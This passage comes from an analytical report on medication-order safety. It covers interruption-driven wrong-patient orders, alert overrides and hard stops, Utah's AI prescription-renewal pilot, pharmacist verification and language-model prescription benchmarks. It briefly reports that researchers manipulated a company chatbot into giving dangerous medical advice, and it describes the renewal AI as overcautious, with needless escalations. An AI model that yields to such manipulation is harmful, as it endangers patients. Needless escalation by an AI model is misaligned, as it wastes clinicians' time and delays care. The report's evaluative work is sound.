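The logs also let researchers telephone clinicians within hours of a wrong-patient order and ask what happened. Interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors, and clicks on a neighbouring name only 10.6%. Fixing the small type and closely spaced patient names that Koppel's team had pointed to would therefore deal with only a small part of the problem.

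Jason Adelman, who helped to develop the method, led a randomised trial of two remedies. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one displayed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click to continue, while the other kept the order screen closed until the doctor typed in the patient's initials, gender and age. Both reduced wrong-patient orders, and typing had the larger effect, cutting them by 41%. This fits the interviews, since a doctor returning from an interruption can click without reading the details but has to look at them to type them.

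Restricting clinicians to one open record at a time, as US guidance had recommended, did not measurably reduce wrong-patient orders compared with allowing four, in a trial covering 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Patient photographs look more promising. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system when the record included a photograph, although the photographs were not assigned at random.

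All of these results count only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected. If a doctor never realises that an order is in the wrong record, the order looks ordinary in the log. Spector and colleagues argue that the errors people catch have the same causes as those that do harm, which is reasonable for interruptions. But a change that made doctors less likely to notice their own mistakes would lower the count and look like an improvement.

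### Why more warnings can stop fewer errors

Warnings prevent errors only if doctors act on them, and doctors override many of them. In the first part of the Iranian study, doctors overrode 176 of 312 dosing warnings (56%).

A doctor may be right to override a warning. Taken together, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (sold as Septra, the drug in the UCSF overdose) can cause dangerous bleeding, and most CPOE systems warn against prescribing both. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at two Philadelphia hospitals still receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients. The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are careless or the warnings are badly chosen. To find out, somebody has to read the patient's chart and judge each override.

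Adding warnings can lead doctors to stop fewer dangerous orders, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous. With narrow settings, the software gives 200 warnings, 50 of them about dangerous orders. Because one warning in four matters, doctors read them and act on 80% of those 50, which stops 40 dangerous orders. The hospital then turns on every rule, and the software gives 2,000 warnings. It now flags 90 of the dangerous orders, but only about one warning in 22 matters. If doctors have learned to click past warnings and act on just 30% of the important ones, they stop 27 dangerous orders instead of 40.

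On a test that counts only whether a warning appears, this hospital's score would rise from 50% to 90% even though more of the dangerous orders reached the pharmacy. The database's 94% is therefore a poor target by itself. Co and colleagues want hospitals to turn on more checks, but say clinicians will tolerate this only if the companies make the warnings more specific. For example, software that checks the patient's latest laboratory results can skip an interaction warning when the risk is low.

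### Blocking an order instead of warning

When doctors ignore a warning, a hospital can make it harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this for orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, or an alert they called a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

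The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocking group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because blocking seemed so obviously better that a control group would be unethical.

The same board stopped it after about six months. Four patients in the blocking group had waited for treatment they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

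At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to a changed order, so blocking led to about 85 more changes. One treatment was delayed for every 21 of these extra changes. Whether the extra changes justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled. The ten-minute measure doesn't show this, and it also counted it as a success when a doctor gave up on a drug the patient needed.

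The trial is a strong argument against blocking combinations that some patients need, at least without a fast way to reach someone who can release the order, but a much weaker one against blocking orders that are never right. Vincristine, a cancer drug, should be given into a vein and can kill if injected into the fluid around the spine. Co and colleagues report that some hospitals leave the spinal route off its order form, which takes no legitimate option away from doctors and adds no warning to click through. An absolute ceiling on a single dose works similarly, provided the hospital sets it above any dose a specialist might legitimately order.

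For everything in between, a warning or a pharmacist's call is probably better than a block. The call had little effect in the Philadelphia trial, but a pharmacist can at least hear why a patient is an exception.

### When the doctor sees the warning

Junior doctors on the Iranian hospital's neonatal ward complained that typing in every order was too slow, so the hospital had nurses enter them instead. Kazemi and colleagues compared two months under each arrangement, covering 158 babies who received antibiotics or drugs for seizures.

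In the first period, doctors typed the orders, saw any warnings as they typed, and a nurse countersigned. In the second, doctors wrote the orders on paper, nurses typed them, and doctors saw any warnings only when they opened the orders on the computer to sign them. The nurses never saw the warnings because the doctors did not want their errors disclosed to nurses.

Doctors accepted 44% of warnings in the first period and 68% in the second. Errors reaching the babies fell from 12.8% to 7.6% of ordered medicines. Overdoses were as common as before but less extreme. In the first period, 16 of 65 were at least double the normal dose, compared with five of 67 in the second. The extra step also led to an error that could not happen when doctors typed the orders themselves. In 22 cases, a doctor accepted a correction on the screen, but the paper order stayed wrong or received a different dose.

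Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about whether doctors or nurses should receive warnings, since only doctors saw them in either period. It provides better evidence about timing. Doctors typing a list of orders want to finish it, but when they open an order to sign it, they are already reviewing it. The second look may have helped even when no warning appeared. But the study had no control group, the second period began about five months after the first ended, and the same doctors may have learned to trust the software.

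The arrangement also depended on the doctor deciding first. These doctors chose each drug and dose, wrote them down, and later checked a typed copy of their own order. A doctor who signs an order someone else chose has no earlier decision to compare it with, so the same warning at the same moment might work less well.

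## Prescriptions renewed or started by AI

People who take a medicine for years eventually run out of authorised refills and need a renewal, which is a prescriber's permission to supply more of the same drug. Renewals also give the prescriber a regular chance to stop or change a medicine that no longer suits the patient.

Utah has been testing AI prescription renewals through a state programme that suspends selected rules so that companies can try out AI. A company in the programme, Doctronic, charges $4 to have an AI system decide whether to renew a prescription for a common long-term condition. According to the Salt Lake Tribune (2026), the contract dates from October 2025 and the first renewals from that December. Doctronic intends the system to make these decisions on its own after a period in which doctors check its work.

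### How the system handles a request

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is still labeled "draft" although all parties signed it in October 2025.

The patient first creates an account and reads a notice that she is dealing with an AI. An outside service confirms her identity. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the patient name on the label matches hers. It then looks up her prescriptions through Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the system must escalate the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

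These steps answer the matching questions. To answer the judgement questions, the system interviews the patient. It asks how she takes the medicine, what it is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. The system then compares her answers with clinical guidelines.

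If Doctronic's AI approves the renewal, it can send a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription to the patient's pharmacy. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, involve conflicting information or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

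The agreement's formulary, or list of permitted drugs, has 192 entries. It includes mild ones such as vitamin C, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm and can disturb it dangerously. Under the agreement, a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before she must see a clinician, and the limit depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

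Security researchers have manipulated the company's public chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice, though the pilot has some separate safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

### How physician review shrinks

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
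| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published accounts differ on these numbers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 and then 1,000 requests in each group of medicines, while the signed agreement counts patients across all medicines. The formulary has nine drug classes, so a separate count for each would require 2,250 reviews in advance instead of 250. The head of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have tightened the rule since.

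The later review in Phase Two is more useful for renewals than for a hospital antibiotic, because a doctor who finds a bad 90-day renewal after a week can still prevent most of the doses. But in Phase Three, 90–95% of the renewals the AI approves would get no doctor's review unless a patient or pharmacist asked for one.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, makes "consistent safety" in Phase One the condition for starting Phase Two. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for passing. Officials will therefore have to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them, which is a weaker test than a threshold set in advance.

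### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which the company cited in its application. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of them. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, so the study hardly tested whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still right for them.

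In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second review, agreement rose to 97%. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and reviewers judged 69% of these escalations right.

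Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 72. The first reviewer would object to six or seven of these, and about two of those objections would remain after the second review. Of the 28 escalated cases, about 19 would need a doctor and nine would not. State officials have described the system as generally overcautious, which fits the nine unnecessary escalations. These take up doctors' time, but they don't offset the renewals that should have gone to a doctor and didn't.

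The rise from 91% to 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the department's letter, the second stage of review covers only cases where the AI and the first doctor disagreed, so it can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Renewals that the first doctor wrongly accepted did not get a second review.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Even if they were all scrupulous, agreement between doctor and AI measures accuracy only if the doctor could have found the AI's mistakes. A doctor who reads the history the AI collected alongside its recommendation is not checking independently. If the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the doctor and the AI will probably both approve the renewal, and this will count as agreement.

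The results still have some value. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors differ over renewals, and the result makes it unlikely that the system was approving requests carelessly. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and said that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings also came from the company, but the state has since begun an outside evaluation. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures.

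### Thirteen safety concerns, out of how many?

On 22 October 2026 the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published later data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 (about a quarter). In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had a safety concern.

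A quarter is far below the 72% in the May results, probably because the two figures have different denominators. For example, a patient who asks for a drug that isn't on the list, or who gives up before the interview ends, has made a request, but the AI has nothing to recommend. If so, the 72% describes the AI's decisions on complete cases, and the later figure is the share of people who turn to the service and get a renewal from it.

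The denominator matters even more for the 13 AI renewals that doctors objected to. Dividing by all 2,317 requests gives 0.6%, which is too low because most of those requests never produced an AI renewal that a doctor could object to. The 13 should be divided by the number of AI renewals that doctors reviewed, which Nonalgorithmic does not give. If all the reviewed renewals were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate was above 2%. If doctors reviewed about 430, the rate was 3%, which would match the company's figure of 97% agreement.

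The 13 cases raised safety concerns, but Doctronic reports no adverse events. As long as doctors approve every renewal in advance, they can stop the ones they object to, so these cases are better evidence about Phase Three than about the pilot so far. If 2% of renewals raise safety concerns, a doctor who samples one renewal in ten would see only about one in ten of those cases.

### What a clean record can rule out

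Suppose instead that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each renewal has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 250 clean reviews, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. With 1,000 it is 0.3%.

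Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that the system could serve tens of thousands of Utah patients in its first year. If 20,000 patients each had one renewal, a serious error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 errors, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 60. Finding no serious errors in Phase One would not be enough to tell whether the number would be zero or 240.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 reviews count as 125 and the limit doubles to 2.4%. If some errors can't be seen in the information reviewers have, no number of clean reviews puts a limit on how often those errors occur.

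The overall limit also does not apply to each drug. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 patients would be about 1.3 per drug, but common blood-pressure and cholesterol medicines will probably account for most of the cases. If 25 of the 250 patients took apixaban and none had a serious error, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be 12%. Counting separately for each class of drugs, as Nonalgorithmic describes, would partly fix this.

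### What a renewal visit can catch

Suppose the 72-year-old woman from the earlier examples also takes metformin for diabetes, and her kidneys have slowly begun to fail. Early kidney disease often has no symptoms, so when the AI asks, she truthfully says that she feels well and has no side effects or new diagnoses. Her pharmacy record shows that she collects the same dose on time. The system reasonably renews the metformin based on her answers, although she may now need a lower dose or a different drug.

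Her family doctor might see the decline in a recent creatinine result. If there is no recent result, the doctor can see that the test is overdue and order one before renewing. The AI also asks about tests, but it depends on what she remembers, and patients rarely know their creatinine level.

Other changes are just as hard to detect from outside the medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives several examples. A hospital may have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. A patient taking an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. A patient taking a drug that can harm a fetus may have become pregnant. Falling blood pressure may mean a dose is now too strong. The Office calls the medical record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data only "a fill record".

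Four researchers made this their central objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. They found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The objection undermines the pilot's main safeguard, because escalation works when a case looks doubtful and the metformin request looks routine.

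The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had raised a related objection in April, writing that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The board, which learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it immediately. Its chair, family doctor Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' histories have often changed when they return after six months.

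### The state's defence

The Department of Commerce refused the next day. In its letter, the department pointed out that the pilot was still in Phase One, so a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision. In a separate statement, reported in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), it said the board's concerns seemed to rest on "misperceptions". The reply is a fair defence of the pilot as it stood that day, but it does not address the board's concern about the phase the pilot is meant to reach, in which doctors do not see most renewals.

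The Office's memorandum, published in May, makes a better argument by comparing the AI with current renewal practice. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and looks only briefly at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines for people whose records they do not have. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from the pharmacy's own records, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. On this view, requiring the AI to have full records would hold it to a standard that several ordinary services do not meet.

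In the same document, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes much of the opposing case. It acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, while a text conversation offers neither. The Office also accepts that past records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

The comparison with the renewal queue is also incomplete, because a hurried clinician who doesn't study the chart can still open it when something seems odd, while an AI without access can't. If ordinary renewals are often careless, that may be a reason to improve them. The Office admits that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody can yet say which process misses more problems.

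The state's case for the pilot is strongest for people who have no doctor. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider. For them, the realistic alternative to an AI renewal may be running out of blood-pressure tablets, which is also dangerous. An AI that misses a few cases of kidney disease could still do more good than harm among these patients. The case is much weaker for patients who use the service to avoid a visit they could easily have made. The pilot's overall effect therefore depends partly on who uses it, and the Office says it does not know how users select themselves.

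The Office considered requiring access to the patient's record, or a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician, for renewal. Instead, it requires Doctronic to recommend one or the other by the patient's second use of the service, and to record the reason if the patient declines. That keeps the service open to people without a doctor, but a patient who declines both still gets a decision based on her own answers and the pharmacy data.

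### Extra rules for particular drugs

The Office defended the softer rule partly by saying that the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the formulary evidently included some of these drugs. Later in the same memorandum, the Office proposed laboratory requirements for drugs on it, and Nonalgorithmic names two more that need blood tests, the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan.

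After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about specific drugs, the Office proposed these safeguards:

| Drug | Before the AI may renew | Later physician review |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs | No AI renewal; remove from the list | – |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Current laboratory results on file; questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting painkillers and planned procedures, with any "yes" going to a doctor; first supply limited to 30 days | Visit at about day 90, then twice a year |
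| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, which are steroids | No AI renewal of short courses with a falling dose | For long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test of kidney function and salts on file within 30 days of the first refill | Visit at day 90 |

These rules are an improvement because they add new information at the checkpoint. A laboratory result can reveal a problem that the patient doesn't know about, and the required visits restore some of what an AI renewal leaves out. The bleeding questions are a weaker check because they rely on the patient noticing and reporting a symptom, but a fixed rule that any "yes" goes to a doctor leaves the AI little room to dismiss the symptom.

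The proposal omits some similar drugs, however. It does not name ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, although ticagrelor is on the original list. Nor does it name furosemide or torsemide, two diuretics that can also upset the body's salts. According to the state's later slides, one drug has been removed from the formulary and the process for "certain drugs" is clearer, but the slides don't name any of these drugs.

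### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced a wider set of health AI pilots. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes projects that include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, covers pilots run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed contracts to test AI tools and report to the state, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

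Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest because its AI will issue initial prescriptions for acne. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that the company plans to introduce the service in three stages. Doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

An AI has to do much more to start a prescription than to renew one. In a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis, chosen the drug and set the dose, and the patient has taken it for some time without obvious trouble. The AI only has to recognise when those decisions no longer hold. For a first prescription, it has to get the diagnosis right and choose among treatments, with no earlier prescription to compare with the result.

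Acne is a sensible first condition for AI prescribing because it is visible and a wrong cream usually does limited harm, although some acne medicines can seriously harm a fetus. Good results with acne would be weak evidence that AI can prescribe safely for more urgent conditions. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, and gave antibiotics as an example. But an AI that mistakes a serious infection for a minor one could delay treatment the patient needs that day.

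### Who signs, and who answers for a mistake

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed people. Doctronic's AI has no licence, but the state's licensing division has promised not to enforce certain rules against the company while it keeps to the agreement. The promise covers renewals the AI authorises and protects any clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. In Phase Three, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the request.

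Utah can set aside only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law, where the position is unsettled. According to KUER's summary of Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A commentator quoted in Deseret News (2026) says the FDA regards autonomous prescribing systems as outside its scope, while some legal experts think they should meet the same standards as medical devices.

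A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI system count as a prescriber if both the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's pilot has the state's authorisation. Under the bill, the FDA could no longer leave the matter to the states. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, one critic of the present route, calls it "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He told the Associated Press that something not human had in effect received a medical licence.

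Liability is just as unclear. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is uncertain whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked the courts to decide. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, and the agreement preserves a patient's right to sue.

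However, when the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May 2026, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to exceed $200. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's later slides list updates to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements, but don't give the new wording.

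The *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper also notes that the terms require individual arbitration, and that the agreement frees the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. Doctronic must log the AI's decisions for review, but a patient may find it hard to get evidence that the AI never asked about her kidneys. The paper lists five parties who might share the blame: the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. In Phase Three, the pharmacist would usually be the only licensed professional among them to see the prescription before the patient takes the medicine.

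## Pharmacist review of orders, and language models as reviewers

In a hospital, the pharmacist who verifies an order is often the last person to ask whether the patient should have the drug at all, because most later checks treat the order as correct.

Suppose the doctor orders the usual adult dose of an antibiotic for the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia. The order looks normal, but the pharmacist sees in her record that her creatinine has risen since yesterday, and uses it with her age and weight to estimate how fast her kidneys will clear the drug. The diagnosis also matters, since a dose that is too high for pneumonia may be right for meningitis. The pharmacist then checks her other medicines and the hospital's guideline, which may favour a different antibiotic because of the bacteria common locally. If something seems wrong, the pharmacist calls the doctor, who may correct the order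 or explain that a kidney specialist recommended the dose an hour ago and has not yet written a note.

Many orders get much less attention than this. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, timed pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals as they verified orders for ten common drugs, and found a median time of ten seconds.

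### How much verification catches

Over six weeks in 2019, pharmacists at 11 US hospitals recorded 7,187 errors that they caught while verifying orders and that the prescriber agreed to correct. Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) report in *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* that about a third involved a wrong dose, rate or frequency, and a fifth were duplicate treatments. In one case, a prescriber who meant to order 16 units of insulin entered 16 units per kilogram, or 984 units. The UCSF overdose involved much the same slip, but here the pharmacist stopped it. In another case, a doctor ordered the blood thinner heparin for a 95-year-old woman who already took warfarin and had come in bleeding.

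Reviewers at the hospitals rated 46.6% of the errors as potentially serious and 2.4% as potentially life-threatening. Ratings varied widely, with one hospital classing 4% of its catches as serious and another 79%, though the second counted only selected units, including intensive care. For their cost estimate, Cabri and colleagues assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening catches prevented an adverse drug event, which is about 92 events from 7,187 total catches.

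The hospitals' totals ranged from 4 to 87 catches per 1,000 patient-days, with a median of 39. Pharmacists chose whether to record each catch, so the range may reflect record-keeping as much as vigilance. Pharmacists intervened on 9.1% of inpatient orders in a Saudi hospital, according to *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)*, and on 3.2% of electronic prescriptions in a Malaysian one, according to *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards*. Such counts include some interventions that deal with drug shortages or hospital policy instead of errors. Nobody counted the errors that pharmacists missed, so none of these figures is an interception rate.

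Studies of language models help fill this gap because they also test pharmacists working alone, for comparison. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists in Singapore fictional cases with 91 planted errors. Without the model, they found 46%. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists review 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate, and the juniors caught 34 of those (55%) without help.

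Both results are far above the 6% to 11% estimated for Boston in 1993, when pharmacists often lacked laboratory results. But they may overstate how well pharmacists verify orders in ordinary practice. The Singapore pharmacists had about 12 minutes per case, or nearly a minute per order, and Ong and colleagues adapted the planted errors from ones that pharmacists had already caught and reported.

### Pharmacists on the ward

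Cabri and colleagues left out errors that pharmacists prevented on ward rounds, where pharmacists can influence an order before the doctor places it. In 1999, Lucian Leape and colleagues reported that preventable harm from prescribing fell after a pharmacist joined rounds in an intensive care unit. A 2008 study led by Rainu Kaushal found fewer serious errors with a full-time pharmacist in a children's intensive care unit, but no clear benefit from part-time pharmacists on general wards.

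*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* found a similar improvement in a surgical intensive care unit. Errors affected 14.1% of the monitored medicines before clinical pharmacists began to intervene, and 5.1% and 3.3% in two later phases. The most common error at the start was failing to prescribe a drug the patient needed. These omissions fell from 361 to 82, although the number of monitored medicines barely changed.

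In the 11 US hospitals, omissions made up less than 4% of the errors caught at verification. A pharmacist reviewing a queue of orders cannot easily notice that an order is missing. Evidence from ward rounds therefore cannot show how well queue review works, and if a faster queue replaced a ward pharmacist, errors the pharmacist would have caught could go unnoticed and unrecorded.

Ward rounds take more time than remote review, however. *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness* reported that, in a children's intensive care unit, reviewing patients' records from the pharmacy took about 108 minutes a day, compared with 240 minutes for accompanying the round.

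In the PINCER trial in English general practice, pharmacists used computer searches to find patients who were already taking hazardous prescriptions, then worked with each practice to correct them. Hazardous prescribing fell more in these practices than in those that received only computerised feedback. The trial supports searching for existing problems and giving a pharmacist time to resolve them, but it did not test pharmacist review of each new order.

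### Letting rules release an order

In automatic verification, software releases any order that meets a set of rules without a pharmacist seeing it first. The share of US hospitals using it for at least some orders rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*. The Joint Commission bans blanket use, but its exceptions allow automatic release in settings such as emergency departments.

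The catch-22 in the title comes from a working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. Regulators want evidence before they accept wider use of the technology, but hospitals cannot gather that evidence without using it. The group advised hospitals to agree on safeguards with their state pharmacy boards, including reliable patient information and standards for high-risk drugs such as opioids.

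Ojha and colleagues partly avoided the problem by running the rules silently. Six pharmacists chose ten drugs that account for many orders, including paracetamol, several laxatives and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, as well as riskier ones such as potassium chloride. To qualify for release, an order had to pass rules on dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions. For five days in April 2022, the software applied these rules in the background while pharmacists verified the same orders without seeing the results.

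| | Pharmacist passed the order | Pharmacist or prescriber changed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules would release it | 7,388 | 105 |
| Rules would hold it for a pharmacist | 5,745 | 166 |

The rules would have released 56% of the 13,404 orders. A pharmacist or prescriber changed or stopped 105 of those (1.4%) during verification. About half of the 105 needed only a different schedule, and another 19 were duplicates where the software and the pharmacist had kept different copies. The researchers found no significant safety problem among the 105.

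This is reassuring for the ten drugs, but the rules did not sort the orders very well. Pharmacists changed or stopped 2.8% of the orders the rules would have held, only twice the share among those the rules would have released. The study also judged the rules against the pharmacist's decision, so it counted any error that both missed as a correct release. The potential time saving is modest too. At ten seconds each, pharmacists across all the Mayo hospitals would spend about 20 hours reviewing the 7,388 orders that passed both reviews.

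A children's emergency department has used automatic release. AHRQ PSNet's *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (2020) summarises a year in which 32,000 of about 46,000 orders bypassed the pharmacist. Reviewers judged fewer than 1% of the 32,000 potentially wrong and found no identifiable harm. Wrong doses made up 90% of the potential errors, and the rest involved the wrong formulation or the wrong patient. Small dosing errors matter more in small children, and a rate just under 1% would still mean about 300 potentially wrong orders a year.

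Some hospitals release prescriptions automatically by default. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a Chinese hospital where prescriptions that satisfy the rules go straight to pricing and dispensing. The software sorts the rest into three levels. At the lowest level, the doctor gets a reminder and can proceed. At the next, the doctor must revise the prescription or record a reason for keeping it.

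The rules for releasing orders automatically depend on the same record entries as the warnings in order-entry software, so if a child's weight is recorded wrongly, both can fail. Automatic verification also removes the pharmacist, who might have noticed that the weight was implausible for the child's age.

### Language models in examinations

A rule can use only the facts its designers anticipated. A language model can also read free text and consider several facts together, so it might be able to review orders that rules have to hold back.

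Many tests of language models as reviewers of medication orders use exam questions. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, took theirs from a national skills competition for Chinese pharmacists. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built a benchmark called RxBench from training textbooks and compared 18 models with 27 hospital pharmacists on 100 of its questions.

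On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, the pharmacists averaged between 83% and 90%, depending on rank, while the best model, Grok 4, scored 94%. Short-answer questions were closer to real review, because the reviewer had to find the errors in a prescription without a list of options. Yang and colleagues scored these with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a reviewer misses errors or reports false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.49, while the pharmacist groups scored between 0.24 and 0.32.

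The models clearly did better on this material, but the comparison favoured them. The pharmacists could not use the reference books they would normally consult, and some of the textbook cases may have been in the models' training data. Both groups also had to assign each problem to one of 14 official categories, which a pharmacist telephoning a doctor does not need to do. The F1 score penalises false alarms but does not show how often a reviewer would interrupt a doctor unnecessarily.

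Language models did much worse on another benchmark, *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to write 2,443 consultations, each containing a planted danger. The model under test chose among three drugs: one unrelated to the complaint, one that would treat it but was unsafe for this patient, and one that was both suitable and safe. DeepSeek-R1 did best, choosing correctly in 59% of cases where the patient had a condition that ruled out a drug and 38% of cases involving an interaction. Guessing would score 33%, and the other seven models all scored below that on interactions.

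A score below chance suggests that the models tended to choose the drug that fitted the complaint and overlook the danger. It could also reflect faults in the answer key, which counted a drug as safe if its database entry did not list the danger in that case. Zhao and colleagues tested no pharmacists, and since every case contained a danger, the benchmark could not measure false alarms. Choosing a drug is also a different task from reviewing someone else's order.

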